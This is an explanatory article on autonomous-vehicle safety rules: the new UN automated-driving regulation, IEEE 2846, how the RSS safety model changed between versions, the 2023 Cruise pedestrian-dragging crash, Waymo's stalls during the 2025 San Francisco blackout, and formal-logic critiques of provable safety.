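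Neither vote put the rules into force immediately. Under the 1958 agreement, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted, and take effect the same day, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported an expected delay of about one month. Under the 1998 agreement, each country begins its own process to bring all or part of the text into national law, and can decline with a written explanation, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

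The new rules rely much less on fixed numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, calls this a "safety assurance" approach. Each manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, and monitor its cars on the road. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

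That phrase now has to cover a child near a school and a left turn across traffic, as well as a motorway cut-in. A proposed amendment to the guidance would leave manufacturers to explain how they determine what such a driver would do, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. They could use a simulated reference driver, a description of good behaviour, or several methods together, with no method presumed better than the others. The guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives mid-September as the date for submitting a revised version.

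If the final guidance follows this proposal, the disagreement between the two simulated drivers could recur on a larger scale. One manufacturer could compare its car with a driver who notices a cut-in late, and another with a driver who anticipates it. An approval authority could reject a weak comparison, but it would have to show that the method was flawed rather than check the car against a fixed number. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China plans mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, so national law may restore some of the fixed numbers.

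### IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions

IEEE published standard 2846 in April 2022. The working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, describes the mandatory part as a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. The standard gives such a set for each scenario it covers, and developers of a safety model must take it into account. One assumption might be that the car ahead will brake no harder than some maximum. The rest of the standard is advisory and describes features that safety models have in common, as well as methods for checking whether a model considers the required assumptions.

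A developer who forgot that the car ahead might brake would have a model that handles steady traffic but fails in the first emergency. A checklist like this catches that omission, but not a poorly chosen value. Suppose two developers both consider how hard the car ahead might brake, and both use the RSS formula at 30 m/s with the other values from the first motorway example. If one assumes braking of up to 6 m/s² and the other allows for 10 m/s², their safe distances are 64 m and 94 m.

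The standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction, so a model can include every listed assumption about other drivers and still treat the sensors' readings as exact. IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

The working group has since completed two more documents. IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice, gives guidance on using the standard in three stages:

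1. Identify which scenarios apply and which road users matter for safety.
2. Decide which assumptions hold at each moment, and update them as the scene changes.
3. Find values or ranges for the assumptions and validate them against a chosen performance target.

The second stage matters, for example, when a car cuts in, because an assumption that the car will stay in its lane should lapse once it starts to leave. The third stage comes closest to supplying the missing numbers, but the developer still chooses the target. The other document, IEEE 2846a-2025, amends the original standard. Its stated scope keeps the minimum set of assumptions and still excludes perception and prediction errors.

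Two white papers accompany the standard. One reviews published research on how road users move. The other, *Example Applications of IEEE Std 2846-2022 to Formal Safety-Related Models*, shows how several formal models use assumptions about foreseeable behaviour. IEEE argues that engineers can verify formal models and that these models make a car's decisions more transparent. A shared list of assumptions helps with transparency because a regulator can compare the values two companies use for the same assumption, but only if the companies disclose them.

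### Taking the values from recorded traffic

One way to fill in the numbers is to measure them, as Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) did in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, following the method of IEEE 2846. They defined general scenarios, identified the quantities that describe road users' motion, judged which matter for safety, and expressed the assumptions as upper or lower bounds. They then used software to extract values for the bounds from UniD, a set of drone recordings made on a German university campus. Designers can use the results to set a model's limits or a test's starting conditions.

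The work shows that the standard's list can lead to actual numbers. Those numbers may not apply elsewhere, since people drive and walk differently on a campus road than on a motorway. Another difficulty, which also affects the limits that *SafeCast* estimates, is that recordings rarely include emergency braking.

Simple probability shows how large the difficulty is. If a developer records $n$ braking episodes and adopts the hardest one as the limit, the chance that the next episode under the same conditions exceeds it is

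$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 1,000 recorded episodes, about one in 1,000 future episodes will be harder than the assumed worst case. If a fleet meets 500,000 such episodes a day, about 500 of them will exceed that limit. Most of these would do no harm, because the gap is usually longer than the minimum. To be 95 per cent confident that drivers exceed a limit less than once in a million episodes, the developer would need about three million recorded episodes with none above it.

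Errors in the recordings also make the extremes unreliable. A tracking program that misplaces a car by half a metre between two frames can record a burst of braking that never happened. If the developer removes implausible values, a real emergency stop may be removed too. Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide how often drivers may exceed the limit.

### Who should choose the values

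The best argument for leaving the choice to developers is that the right value changes with the road and the car. The UN cut-in formula assumes a fixed braking rate of 6 m/s², but on the snowy road considered earlier a car can brake at only about 2 m/s². At 60 km/h, it would need almost 10 m, instead of 4.5 m, to avoid hitting a car doing 40 km/h. The regulation requires a car to adapt its speed to the weather, which helps, but the formula has no term for grip. A developer can vary the value from minute to minute. Legal figures also become outdated, as the excused cut-ins show, and each change to a UN regulation must go through the treaty's procedures.

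But some of these values affect people who never chose them. A driver on the motorway can't know whether the automated car pulling out ahead was programmed to expect braking at 2 m/s² or 5 m/s². A manufacturer that assumes the car ahead will brake more gently needs 30 m less road in the example above. Its cars make quicker progress, but the people in the car ahead share the risk. Competition could push companies toward riskier values even if they all mean well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, even though their own company would have to obey them.

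A legal figure also makes inspection easier. A track test can show whether a car avoids a cut-in at 4.5 m. A safety case takes more expertise to judge, and outsiders may never see its details. Even under Regulation 157, a manufacturer may keep its detailed safety analysis confidential, as long as the authority can inspect it.

The arguments on each side apply to different values, so a regulator could set some and leave others to developers. The law would limit what an automated car may demand of other people, such as the 3 m/s² of braking that Regulation 157 allows it to impose on a driver behind. Developers would set the values for their own car's brakes, sensors and reaction time, and would have to publish and prove them. Assumptions about other drivers' behaviour are harder to assign, because that behaviour varies by place but the people affected can't negotiate the assumptions. A legal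 minimum that lets developers be more cautious seems better than leaving these assumptions entirely to either the law or developers, provided that regulators also check the effect on the driver behind, whom a more cautious braking assumption can leave worse off.

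## When the safe fallback causes harm: stopping and pulling over

Most of the designs described so far assume that a car in trouble can make itself safe by stopping. The basic RSS response to danger ahead is to brake, and the fallback paths that Pek verified mostly end at a standstill. When an automated car can't continue its trip, it tries to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, usually by stopping in its lane or pulling over.

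Two events in San Francisco show how stopping or pulling over can cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged an injured woman along the street while trying to pull over. In December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights during a power cut and helped block streets. Nothing indicates that either company certified these manoeuvres under RSS, so the events are evidence about the common design assumption that such manoeuvres are safe, rather than about a failed proof.

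### Why stopping counts as the cautious choice

If a car's sensors fail at 25 mph (40 km/h), it travels 11 m blind every second, but it can stop in 1.4 seconds by braking at 8 m/s². (Examples in this section without a named source are original calculations.) Once stationary, it adds no speed of its own to a collision, and drivers who can see it can avoid it. Under the basic RSS rules, it may also stand there indefinitely on a straight road, because the traffic behind has to keep its distance.

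Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE J3016, the car industry's vocabulary for automated driving, defines a "minimal risk condition" only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available.

The remaining risk depends on where the car stops. The human driver in the earlier car-following example needs 109 m to stop from 30 m/s (about 67 mph), but only 26 m from 25 mph. A car stopped in its lane just beyond a bend is therefore much more dangerous on a motorway than on a city street. Pulling over protects the traffic behind, but the car has to move again, possibly with damaged sensors, and must correctly judge that the space it moves through is empty.

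Cruise's cars chose between these options according to how much of the system still worked. A car with a minor fault finished its shift or returned to the depot, and one with a more serious fault pulled over. If the main driving software partly failed, the car slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. If that software failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

The car followed a separate but similar protocol after collisions. If the software rated a collision as severe, the car made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but it could pull over after a milder one. The car could therefore pull over after a severe collision if the software mistakenly rated it as mild.

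### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman started across a crosswalk in central San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A Cruise car with nobody inside and a human-driven Nissan were approaching side by side on a green light. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

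Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent's partly redacted review is part of Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). The times and speeds below come from that review and from Koopman's reading of it. Times are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | Event | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
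| −7.9 to −5.3 s | She enters the crosswalk and crosses the Cruise car's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph | Once out of the lane, she will stay out |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph and does not slow | Other road users matter only if their predicted paths cross the car's own |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 m ahead | The software will keep track of a person it has already identified |
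| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer at 19.1 mph | |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h); the software records a side impact | The last tracked position shows where the impact was |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to pull over, with her underneath | The map is correct and the way is clear |
| 5.8 s | Uneven wheel rotation triggers a fault response | |
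| 8.8 s | The car stops for good after about 20 feet (6 m), having reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) | |

The Cruise car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and almost five seconds before its own impact, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. According to Koopman, Cruise staff later called the idea of following a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". In the terms of a formal standard, they treated it as outside the reasonable worst case.

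Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have prevented contact, since the Nissan struck her more than two seconds before that point.

The review is more persuasive about human drivers. It estimates that they take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. To meet the same deadline, a driver would have had to respond to the Nissan's collision within about 2.1 seconds, which only the quickest would have managed. Koopman adds that the car had sped up while the pedestrian was crossing directly in front of it, although California law requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

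### Why the car moved again

The software used the object's last detected position to determine which part of the car had been hit. The lidar sensors that supplied this position could detect little of a person lying so close to the car. Just before impact, they detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side collision and commanded the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

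The protocol cautiously treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. By then the software no longer reliably recognised her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that, because of this assumption, losing the classification made no difference to what the car did after the crash. The assumption still didn't protect her, because the software was wrong about where she was.

The manoeuvre was also unnecessary. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to take it, but the software rejected the spot because a lane edge was mislabelled on the map. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact and saw the car already pulling over. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

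A different fallback ended the dragging. Her body was holding back one of the wheels, and the mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a state that required it to stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

The RSS distance rules would probably not have prevented the second movement, because the software's model of the road did not include the woman under the car. Koopman proposes a stricter rule that a car may not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also recommends that the car wait briefly for a remote operator, even if it blocks traffic.

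### The recall and the software change

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The department also accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging at their first meeting. Two days later, Cruise stopped all its driverless service.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, covers 950 units of its driving system. According to the report, the car could try to pull over when it should have stayed still after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it. Cruise changed the collision-detection software and stated that, with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The filing doesn't explain how the new software recognises this kind of collision.

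Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 950 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would have one every three and a half months to three years. The estimate is of the same order as the overall American road death rate, which is about one per 74 million miles according to official figures cited in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). Not every such collision would be fatal, but a single flaw in a safety manoeuvre could still make a large fleet noticeably more dangerous.

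The US regulator, NHTSA, closed its own investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operations by then and that none of Cruise's software was running on public roads. There is therefore little evidence of how well the corrected version would have worked in driverless service.

Stopping caused problems for Cruise, as did pulling over. In a 2022 recall filing about an earlier crash, Cruise said its car had stopped to avoid a predicted collision and to leave the other vehicle a way through. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) describes another recall, of 1,194 vehicles that might brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist approached from behind.

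### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo explained what happened a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

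This can happen quickly. Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they handle 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive every minute, few cars wait long. If the rate doubles to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars that each behaved cautiously are standing in the road, and the latest faces a ten-minute wait.

Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in stages. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the service was running again by Sunday evening. The company began sending its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews.

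The remedy makes the cars depend more on their own judgement. Waymo reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but doesn't say how many of those crossings a person had confirmed. Even 7,000 unaided crossings without a mistake would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an error rate above about one in 2,300, so another day like it could still result in about three mistakes.

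It is also unclear how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. The company mainly blames the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals, which is plausible because human drivers had to cope with the same junctions. In its account, the company does not say how many cars stalled or how long the delays were.

### When many cars stop at once

RSS compares the ego vehicle with one other road user at a time, so it cannot account for the fact that 199 other cars have already stopped in the same district. Each stopped car can comply with RSS towards all its neighbours while the group blocks a street. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society drew attention to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote operators treat every car separately.

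Koopman and Widen had listed a power cut at traffic signals among the events that could affect hundreds of automated cars at once. Human drivers respond to a dark signal in different ways, but cars that share one computer driver tend to respond in the same way. A safety forecast that treats the cars' failures as independent is then wrong, much as it is when sensors fail in the same snowstorm.

A stopped car can harm people who are nowhere near it. Koopman and Widen recount that in the years before the power cut, San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74. Some of the cars had immobilised themselves to avoid a crash. None of the cases definitively led to an injury.

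### Whether stopping is still the right default

Defenders of the minimal risk condition can fairly reply that these are rare failures of a good rule. A car that can't see, steer or brake properly should not keep driving, and in a city it is usually safer stopped. The Cruise crash supports this view. The emergency stop was the right decision, the injured woman was hurt further because the car started moving again, and the dragging ended when the car automatically stopped a second time.

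No one can tell from the published figures how often the rule works. Cruise identified 2,759 reports about how its cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions, and NHTSA analysed them. The reports included 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians and five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The agency doesn't break them down by whether a car stopped, pulled over or drove on. To test the rule, someone would have to count every fallback stop, including the uneventful ones, and record what happened to the traffic around it.

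The two events also suggest opposite fixes. After the Cruise crash, the obvious precaution was to keep the car still until a person had looked at the scene. But in the power cut, cars that stayed still while waiting for a person to answer blocked the streets, and Waymo cleared them by having the cars pull over. Koopman suspects that pressure to avoid blocking traffic had also shaped Cruise's design, because the company had been heavily criticized for stranded cars before one of its cars dragged someone while pulling out of the traffic lane.

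A company can resolve much of this by treating collisions differently from dark traffic signals. A car that has just hit something should wait for an operator, since moving could be fatal and such collisions are rare. A car at a dark signal with a clear view has less reason to wait, and operators could answer the collision cases first. This works as long as most of the fleet is undamaged and operators can reach it.

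An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights and the mobile network while debris strikes many cars at once, giving each a good reason to stay where it is. A group of robotaxis in San Francisco were already stranded once after a concert overloaded the mobile network. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that when a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. That proof would have to cover the whole fleet, including which cars may move to clear a route for fire engines when no operator can confirm that nothing is underneath those cars.

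## Why the gaps are hard to foresee

Cruise's engineers designed their car to pull over after a minor collision but did not account for a person lying underneath it. A formal standard can contain the same kind of omission even if all its theorems are correct.

### What a proof can check

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from definitions, but not that the definitions describe a real road. In an early version of the RSS paper, from 2017, the main theorem depends on a definition of blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built it up in four steps:

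1. They defined which car is to blame for a collision.
2. They called a state safe if a car that brakes as hard as it can from then on, while straightening up in its lane, will have no accident for which it is to blame.
3. They called a command cautious if it leads to a safe state, whatever other vehicles do within reasonable limits.
4. They proved that a car that starts in a safe state and issues only cautious commands, or brakes fully when none exists, never has an accident for which it is to blame.

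Any mistake in the first step carries through to the last. Suppose the definition blamed the front car for every rear-end collision. A car with nobody behind it could then ram the one ahead, and the theorem would still hold. The 2017 version also argues that if no car is ever to blame for an accident, there will be no accidents, because by definition every accident has at least one car to blame. That argument would work equally well with a definition that always blamed the front car.

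For each driving rule, Hasuo asks for a safety proof, which shows that the car will not collide if others behave responsibly, and a responsibility proof, which shows that the car itself follows the five RSS rules so that others can rely on it. In his example of one car following another, the safety proof is a theorem, but he calls the responsibility proof an informal argument because the five rules are in everyday language. He reasons that the car obeys rule 5, the duty to avoid a crash without causing another, because it never hits the car in front. But the example has only two cars, so it cannot show whether braking would cause a crash with a car behind.

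A theorem prover, such as the one Strauss and Mitsch used, catches errors in reasoning and requires precise definitions. Definition 11, as printed in the later RSS paper, calculates a car's future velocity by adding the integral of its velocity instead of its acceleration. A human reader corrects this without thinking, but a theorem prover would not. The prover would still accept an assumed braking limit of 8 m/s², although some cars can brake at 12 m/s², because it doesn't check assumptions against real cars.

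### How RSS changed between 2017 and 2018

In the 2017 version, the main theorem comes after 14 definitions. The sixth version, from 2018, has 26 definitions, and several of the original ones have changed.

| Subject | 2017 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Who is to blame for a collision | What each car must do once a situation is dangerous |
| Braking by the car behind | As hard as the car in front | At a lower minimum rate |
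| Cutting in | Blame depends on sideways speed and distance from the lane centre | Duties depend on which gap became too small last |
| Mistakes by others | No duty to make up for them | Duty to evade if a legal manoeuvre exists |
| Junctions and roundabouts | Left for a longer version | Definitions 14 to 18 |
| Places without lanes | Not covered | Definitions 19 to 22 |
| Pedestrians | The car is to blame, with three exceptions | Blame depends on paths, priority and distance |
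| Hidden road users | A limit on speed from the moment they come into view | Limits on average speed while hidden; a car may also ignore situations that only rule-breaking could produce |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain some of these changes, such as the duty to evade, which they added because a careful driver can often prevent a crash that someone else is about to cause. The reasons for others have to be inferred. In 2017 they assumed that both cars could brake equally hard. With braking of 8 m/s² and the other values from the first motorway example, that gives a safe distance of about 21 m, compared with 83 m in the later version. If the car behind managed only 7 m/s², it would hit the leader with a speed difference of about 30 km/h. (Examples in this section without a named source are original calculations.)

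The 2017 rule for cutting in had a different weakness. It blamed both cars for an unsafe cut-in unless one was clearly closer to the centre of its lane and was not moving sideways faster than the other. A driver slightly off-centre could so share the blame for someone else's reckless manoeuvre. The later version replaced this test with a safe sideways distance, which also gives a warning before the cars' paths overlap. But the change created the loophole described earlier, in which a car claims space in the next lane by moving towards the line and then slowing down.

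The rule for pedestrians changed most. In the 2017 version, a car that hit a pedestrian was always to blame unless it had stopped, the pedestrian had run into its side, or the pedestrian had been moving faster than a set limit, which the paper informally calls superhuman speed. The 2017 version also notes that a child can be hidden between parked cars and that a driver must be prepared for the worst. In the 2018 version, a car may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step into its path.

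The two versions therefore assign blame in opposite ways for a crash like the one in Santa Monica, although both come with a proof that accidents disappear if everyone complies. Under the 2017 definition, a car that hit a nine-year-old with its front corner would be to blame. Unless a regulator had set stricter limits for that street, the 2018 definition would let the car assume she would stay hidden, so it would not be to blame. The change makes ordinary driving possible but removes protection that the earlier definition gave to children.

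This history is good evidence that capable designers miss gaps. It doesn't show that RSS is worse than other standards, because Mobileye published its drafts while most manufacturers keep their driving rules private.

### One other car at a time

RSS checks road users one at a time partly to save computation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a crude description of one car, using six quantities with ten possible values each, requires a million states. Describing $k$ cars together requires $10^{6k}$ states, or $10^{30}$ for five cars. Checking the five cars separately takes five calculations.

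Separate checks also make it easier to avoid contradictory duties, though junctions took some care. If a car measured its position relative to its own route for one neighbour and a different route for another, it could have to steer in two directions at once. A car approaching from a side road would also count as moving sideways very fast towards a car on the main road, which would have to brake despite having priority. The 2018 definitions avoid this by defining each car's response as braking along its own route. In car parks, too, the response does not depend on the other vehicle's direction, because otherwise a car caught between two others might have no legal response.

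These pairwise checks cover collisions between the ego vehicle and one other road user, but not collisions between two other road users that the ego vehicle helped cause. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* gives two examples. In one, the ego vehicle brakes repeatedly until a car further back hits the car directly behind it. In the other, the ego vehicle suddenly moves over two lanes, and a startled driver swerves into a third car.

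Adding a third car to the earlier example of a needless stop on the motorway shows this. When the ego vehicle braked from 30 m/s at 8 m/s², the human driver 60 m behind stopped with 7 m to spare. Suppose a third driver, 30 m further back and at the same speed, reacts and brakes in the same way as the second. The third driver needs a gap of 45 m to avoid a collision, and so hits the second car with a speed difference of about 38 km/h. If the ego vehicle had braked at 4 m/s², both drivers could have stopped in time, the second by braking at about 3.5 m/s² and the third at about 4 m/s². Under RSS, only the third driver is to blame, for following too closely.

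### Translating the rules into logic

In that paper, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas used deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. In ordinary logic, anything necessary is also true, so obligation can't be treated as necessity, since people and cars sometimes fail to do what they ought to do. In the logic they chose, a car "sees to it" that something happens if its action guarantees the result, whatever everyone else does. The car ought to see to it if all its best available actions guarantee the result.

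Writing the rules this way exposed several problems:

- **Rule 1, on hitting someone from behind.** A simple translation leaves the duty in force even when a crash has become unavoidable, so no controller could meet it. The researchers changed it to a duty not to bring about a crash that the car could still avoid. This solves the problem, but the duty now lapses while braking could still make the crash less severe.
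- **Rule 3, on right of way.** If nobody may take priority and nobody has to give it, traffic stops. The first translation also produced an absurd duty: a car sliding into a junction on a wet road would have to make everyone else give way. The researchers replaced it with a shared duty to let someone go and an individual duty not to go without permission.
- **Rules 3 and 6 together.** Rule 6, which the researchers took from a passage in the RSS paper, tells a car not to wait forever for a perfect gap. A car can have both duties only if its best actions leave open a future in which it takes priority without permission. It must then turn away from that future later. The researchers call this result counter-intuitive.

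The analysis omits rule 4 as too vague, and it also omits rule 5. Those rules cover hidden pedestrians and evasive manoeuvres, where some of the most serious loopholes in the earlier examples occur. The analysis also leaves out speeds and distances, so its results do not depend on any particular car, but it cannot reveal problems with a braking limit or a response time.

They also argue that RSS lets a car facilitate accidents between others. RSS does not require a car to refrain from facilitating them, and in their logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing. The step is valid, but "doing" in this logic means guaranteeing the result. A car that brakes repeatedly makes a crash behind it more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The logical result therefore doesn't quite cover their own examples, though the examples are convincing without it.

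*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021), a longer version of the work, reaches the same conclusion and calls for RSS to be refined. It also treats assertive driving as a permission, whereas the earlier paper treated it as an obligation. This is a large difference between two readings of the same English passage, since a car that is permitted to push into a gap can still wait.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

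Road tests can reveal problems that nobody thought to define, but only if the problems occur during the test. The 13 per cent chance mentioned at the beginning, of a dangerous car finishing its trial without a fatal accident, comes from a lemma by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. It covers any event with probability $p$ per trial, where $p$ is below 0.1, over $1/p$ trials:

$$P(\text{no events}) = (1-p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.135$$

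The proof uses the inequality $1-p \ge e^{-2p}$ and raises both sides to the power $1/p$. The resulting bound is quite loose, since for small $p$ the actual probability is close to $1/e$, or 37 per cent. A test as long as the average interval between crashes therefore misses the problem more than a third of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the test must be about three times as long.

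Finding many rare problems is harder still. Suppose a standard has 100 separate gaps, each causing a crash once every 10 million hours. Together they cause a crash every 100,000 hours. A test of that length reveals one gap on average, and fixing it removes only 1 per cent of the risk.

Engineers could instead count disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over because the car was about to do something unsafe. These happen more often than crashes, so they provide more data. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near-accidents predict accidents well in rare, difficult cases, and a company can reduce the count by testing on quiet roads. They also reject tests based on a list of scenarios, because developers may tune a car to the list and passing it is weak evidence of safety in other situations. The same objection applies to RSS. Its designers wrote definitions for the scenarios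 they had thought of, and the 2018 version had to add several that the first had left out.

A simulator can provide billions of miles cheaply, but engineers have to show that it matches reality. Suppose they have shown that it predicts one driving program's crash rate to within one in a billion. They then install a new program that, with a probability of one in 100 million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old program never did this, so the earlier validation didn't test whether the simulator correctly models people's reactions to it. The simulator could therefore miss a crash risk ten times as large as the permitted error.

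A simulator validated on older behaviour is least reliable at predicting how people will react when an automated car brakes or pulls out in an unfamiliar way, and several loopholes in RSS depend on those reactions. If the simulator correctly calculates stopping distances for one program, though, it will usually do so for the next, because the physics doesn't change.

### Planners that drive at the limit

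Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a comfortable driving policy to rarely need the safety limits. Their planner chooses manoeuvres by scores that can include progress, comfort and staying on the route. The comfort criterion discourages hard braking and sharp turns by the ego vehicle, but not necessarily manoeuvres that inconvenience or endanger other people.

Suppose an automated car at 20 m/s is about to change lanes in front of a human driver at 30 m/s. It can take a gap of 114 m now, the minimum in the earlier example, or wait five seconds for one of 200 m. The lane change feels the same to the passengers, so a planner optimized for progress takes the smaller gap. A human driver might sometimes wait, but if the planner makes the same choice at every opportunity, it will normally change lanes at the minimum distance.

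A similar problem arises with speed near pedestrians. Driving past a group of children at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 1.8 seconds over 100 m. If RSS treats both speeds as compliant and the planner's score includes no penalty for risk, the time saved favors 50. In the earlier example, the car stopped in time from 40 km/h but hit a pedestrian at 29 km/h when it started from 50.

This can happen without anyone intending it, and a planner may find combinations of permitted actions that its designers never considered. But these examples show only what the incentives favour. How strongly a real planner responds depends on everything else in its score. Engineers could test whether a planner treats the limit as a target by training the same planner with several limits and checking whether the gaps it leaves change with the limit.

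### A dispute over provably safe cars

In 2024, David Manheim, who writes about the risks of AI, used RSS as his main example in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. He proposed combining mathematically verified basic software, sensors with known failure rates and the RSS rules. A neural network could still drive the car, while simpler verified code blocked any action that broke the rules. In his original post, he claimed that if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

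One commenter called this obviously false. He pointed out that a car might misjudge a slippery road, misread the road layout or have to drive around an obstruction. He also wrongly claimed that RSS did not mention pedestrians, though the paper has a section on them. He then argued that the paper assumes pedestrians follow the rules too, so a car could comply and still drive recklessly around people who do not.

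Manheim replied that engineers already have methods for analysing slippery roads. He clarified that he had meant only that the car would not *cause* accidents, changing "have" to "cause", and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes. These corrections make the claim more accurate but much narrower. The examples of the hidden child and the pedestrian at a red light support much of the commenter's objection, although RSS does require more care on residential streets.

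Another commenter found that Mobileye's website illustrates rule 4 with a school drop-off zone, where people drive carefully because children are unpredictable. But the formal definition allows a car to assume that a hidden child will not step out. Someone who read only the website would reasonably expect more protection than the definition provides.

The word "cause" also led to difficulties. A third commenter asked whether a crash on an oily road is caused by a saboteur who poured the oil or by the driver of a lorry that tipped over, and whether a crash on an icy road is caused by the city, which could have salted it earlier. RSS avoids such questions by making a road user responsible if it failed to respond properly. Manheim described rule 5 as generally unnecessary for a guarantee that the car is not at fault. The proof that nobody crashes if everyone complies doesn't need the rule, but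 the 2018 paper makes a legal evasive manoeuvre part of the proper response, so a car that could have made one and didn't would be responsible.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised a more general objection. He wrote that established safety engineering works well for known hazards, but a car also has to recognise when it is facing something new. It must predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles. That would require a perfect estimate of its own ignorance. He considers this impossible and concluded that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim agreed with this as a general statement but did not accept it as an objection to his narrower claim about causing accidents.

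The two positions are compatible. Engineers can prove that a car will not be at fault under stated assumptions, but Dietterich objects that nobody can prove the assumptions will always hold. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", which led Manheim to change his title, and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. That measure works for sensor error but is less reliable when an assumption about other road users also determines what the ego vehicle may do. The braking limit is an example, because allowing for harder braking by the car ahead also permits the ego vehicle to brake harder.

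### Looking for gaps before a crash

A computer can find some gaps by checking whether a driving program has a particular duty. The method in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* represents the program as a network of states and actions, with a score for each step. It finds the actions that lead to the best scores, then checks whether all of them guarantee that the duty is met. The score could be the shortest time to collision along the way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later built a working version and applied it to a published motorway controller. The method can show that an expected duty is missing, but an engineer has to think of the duty first. The computing time can also grow exponentially with the length of the formula that describes the duty.

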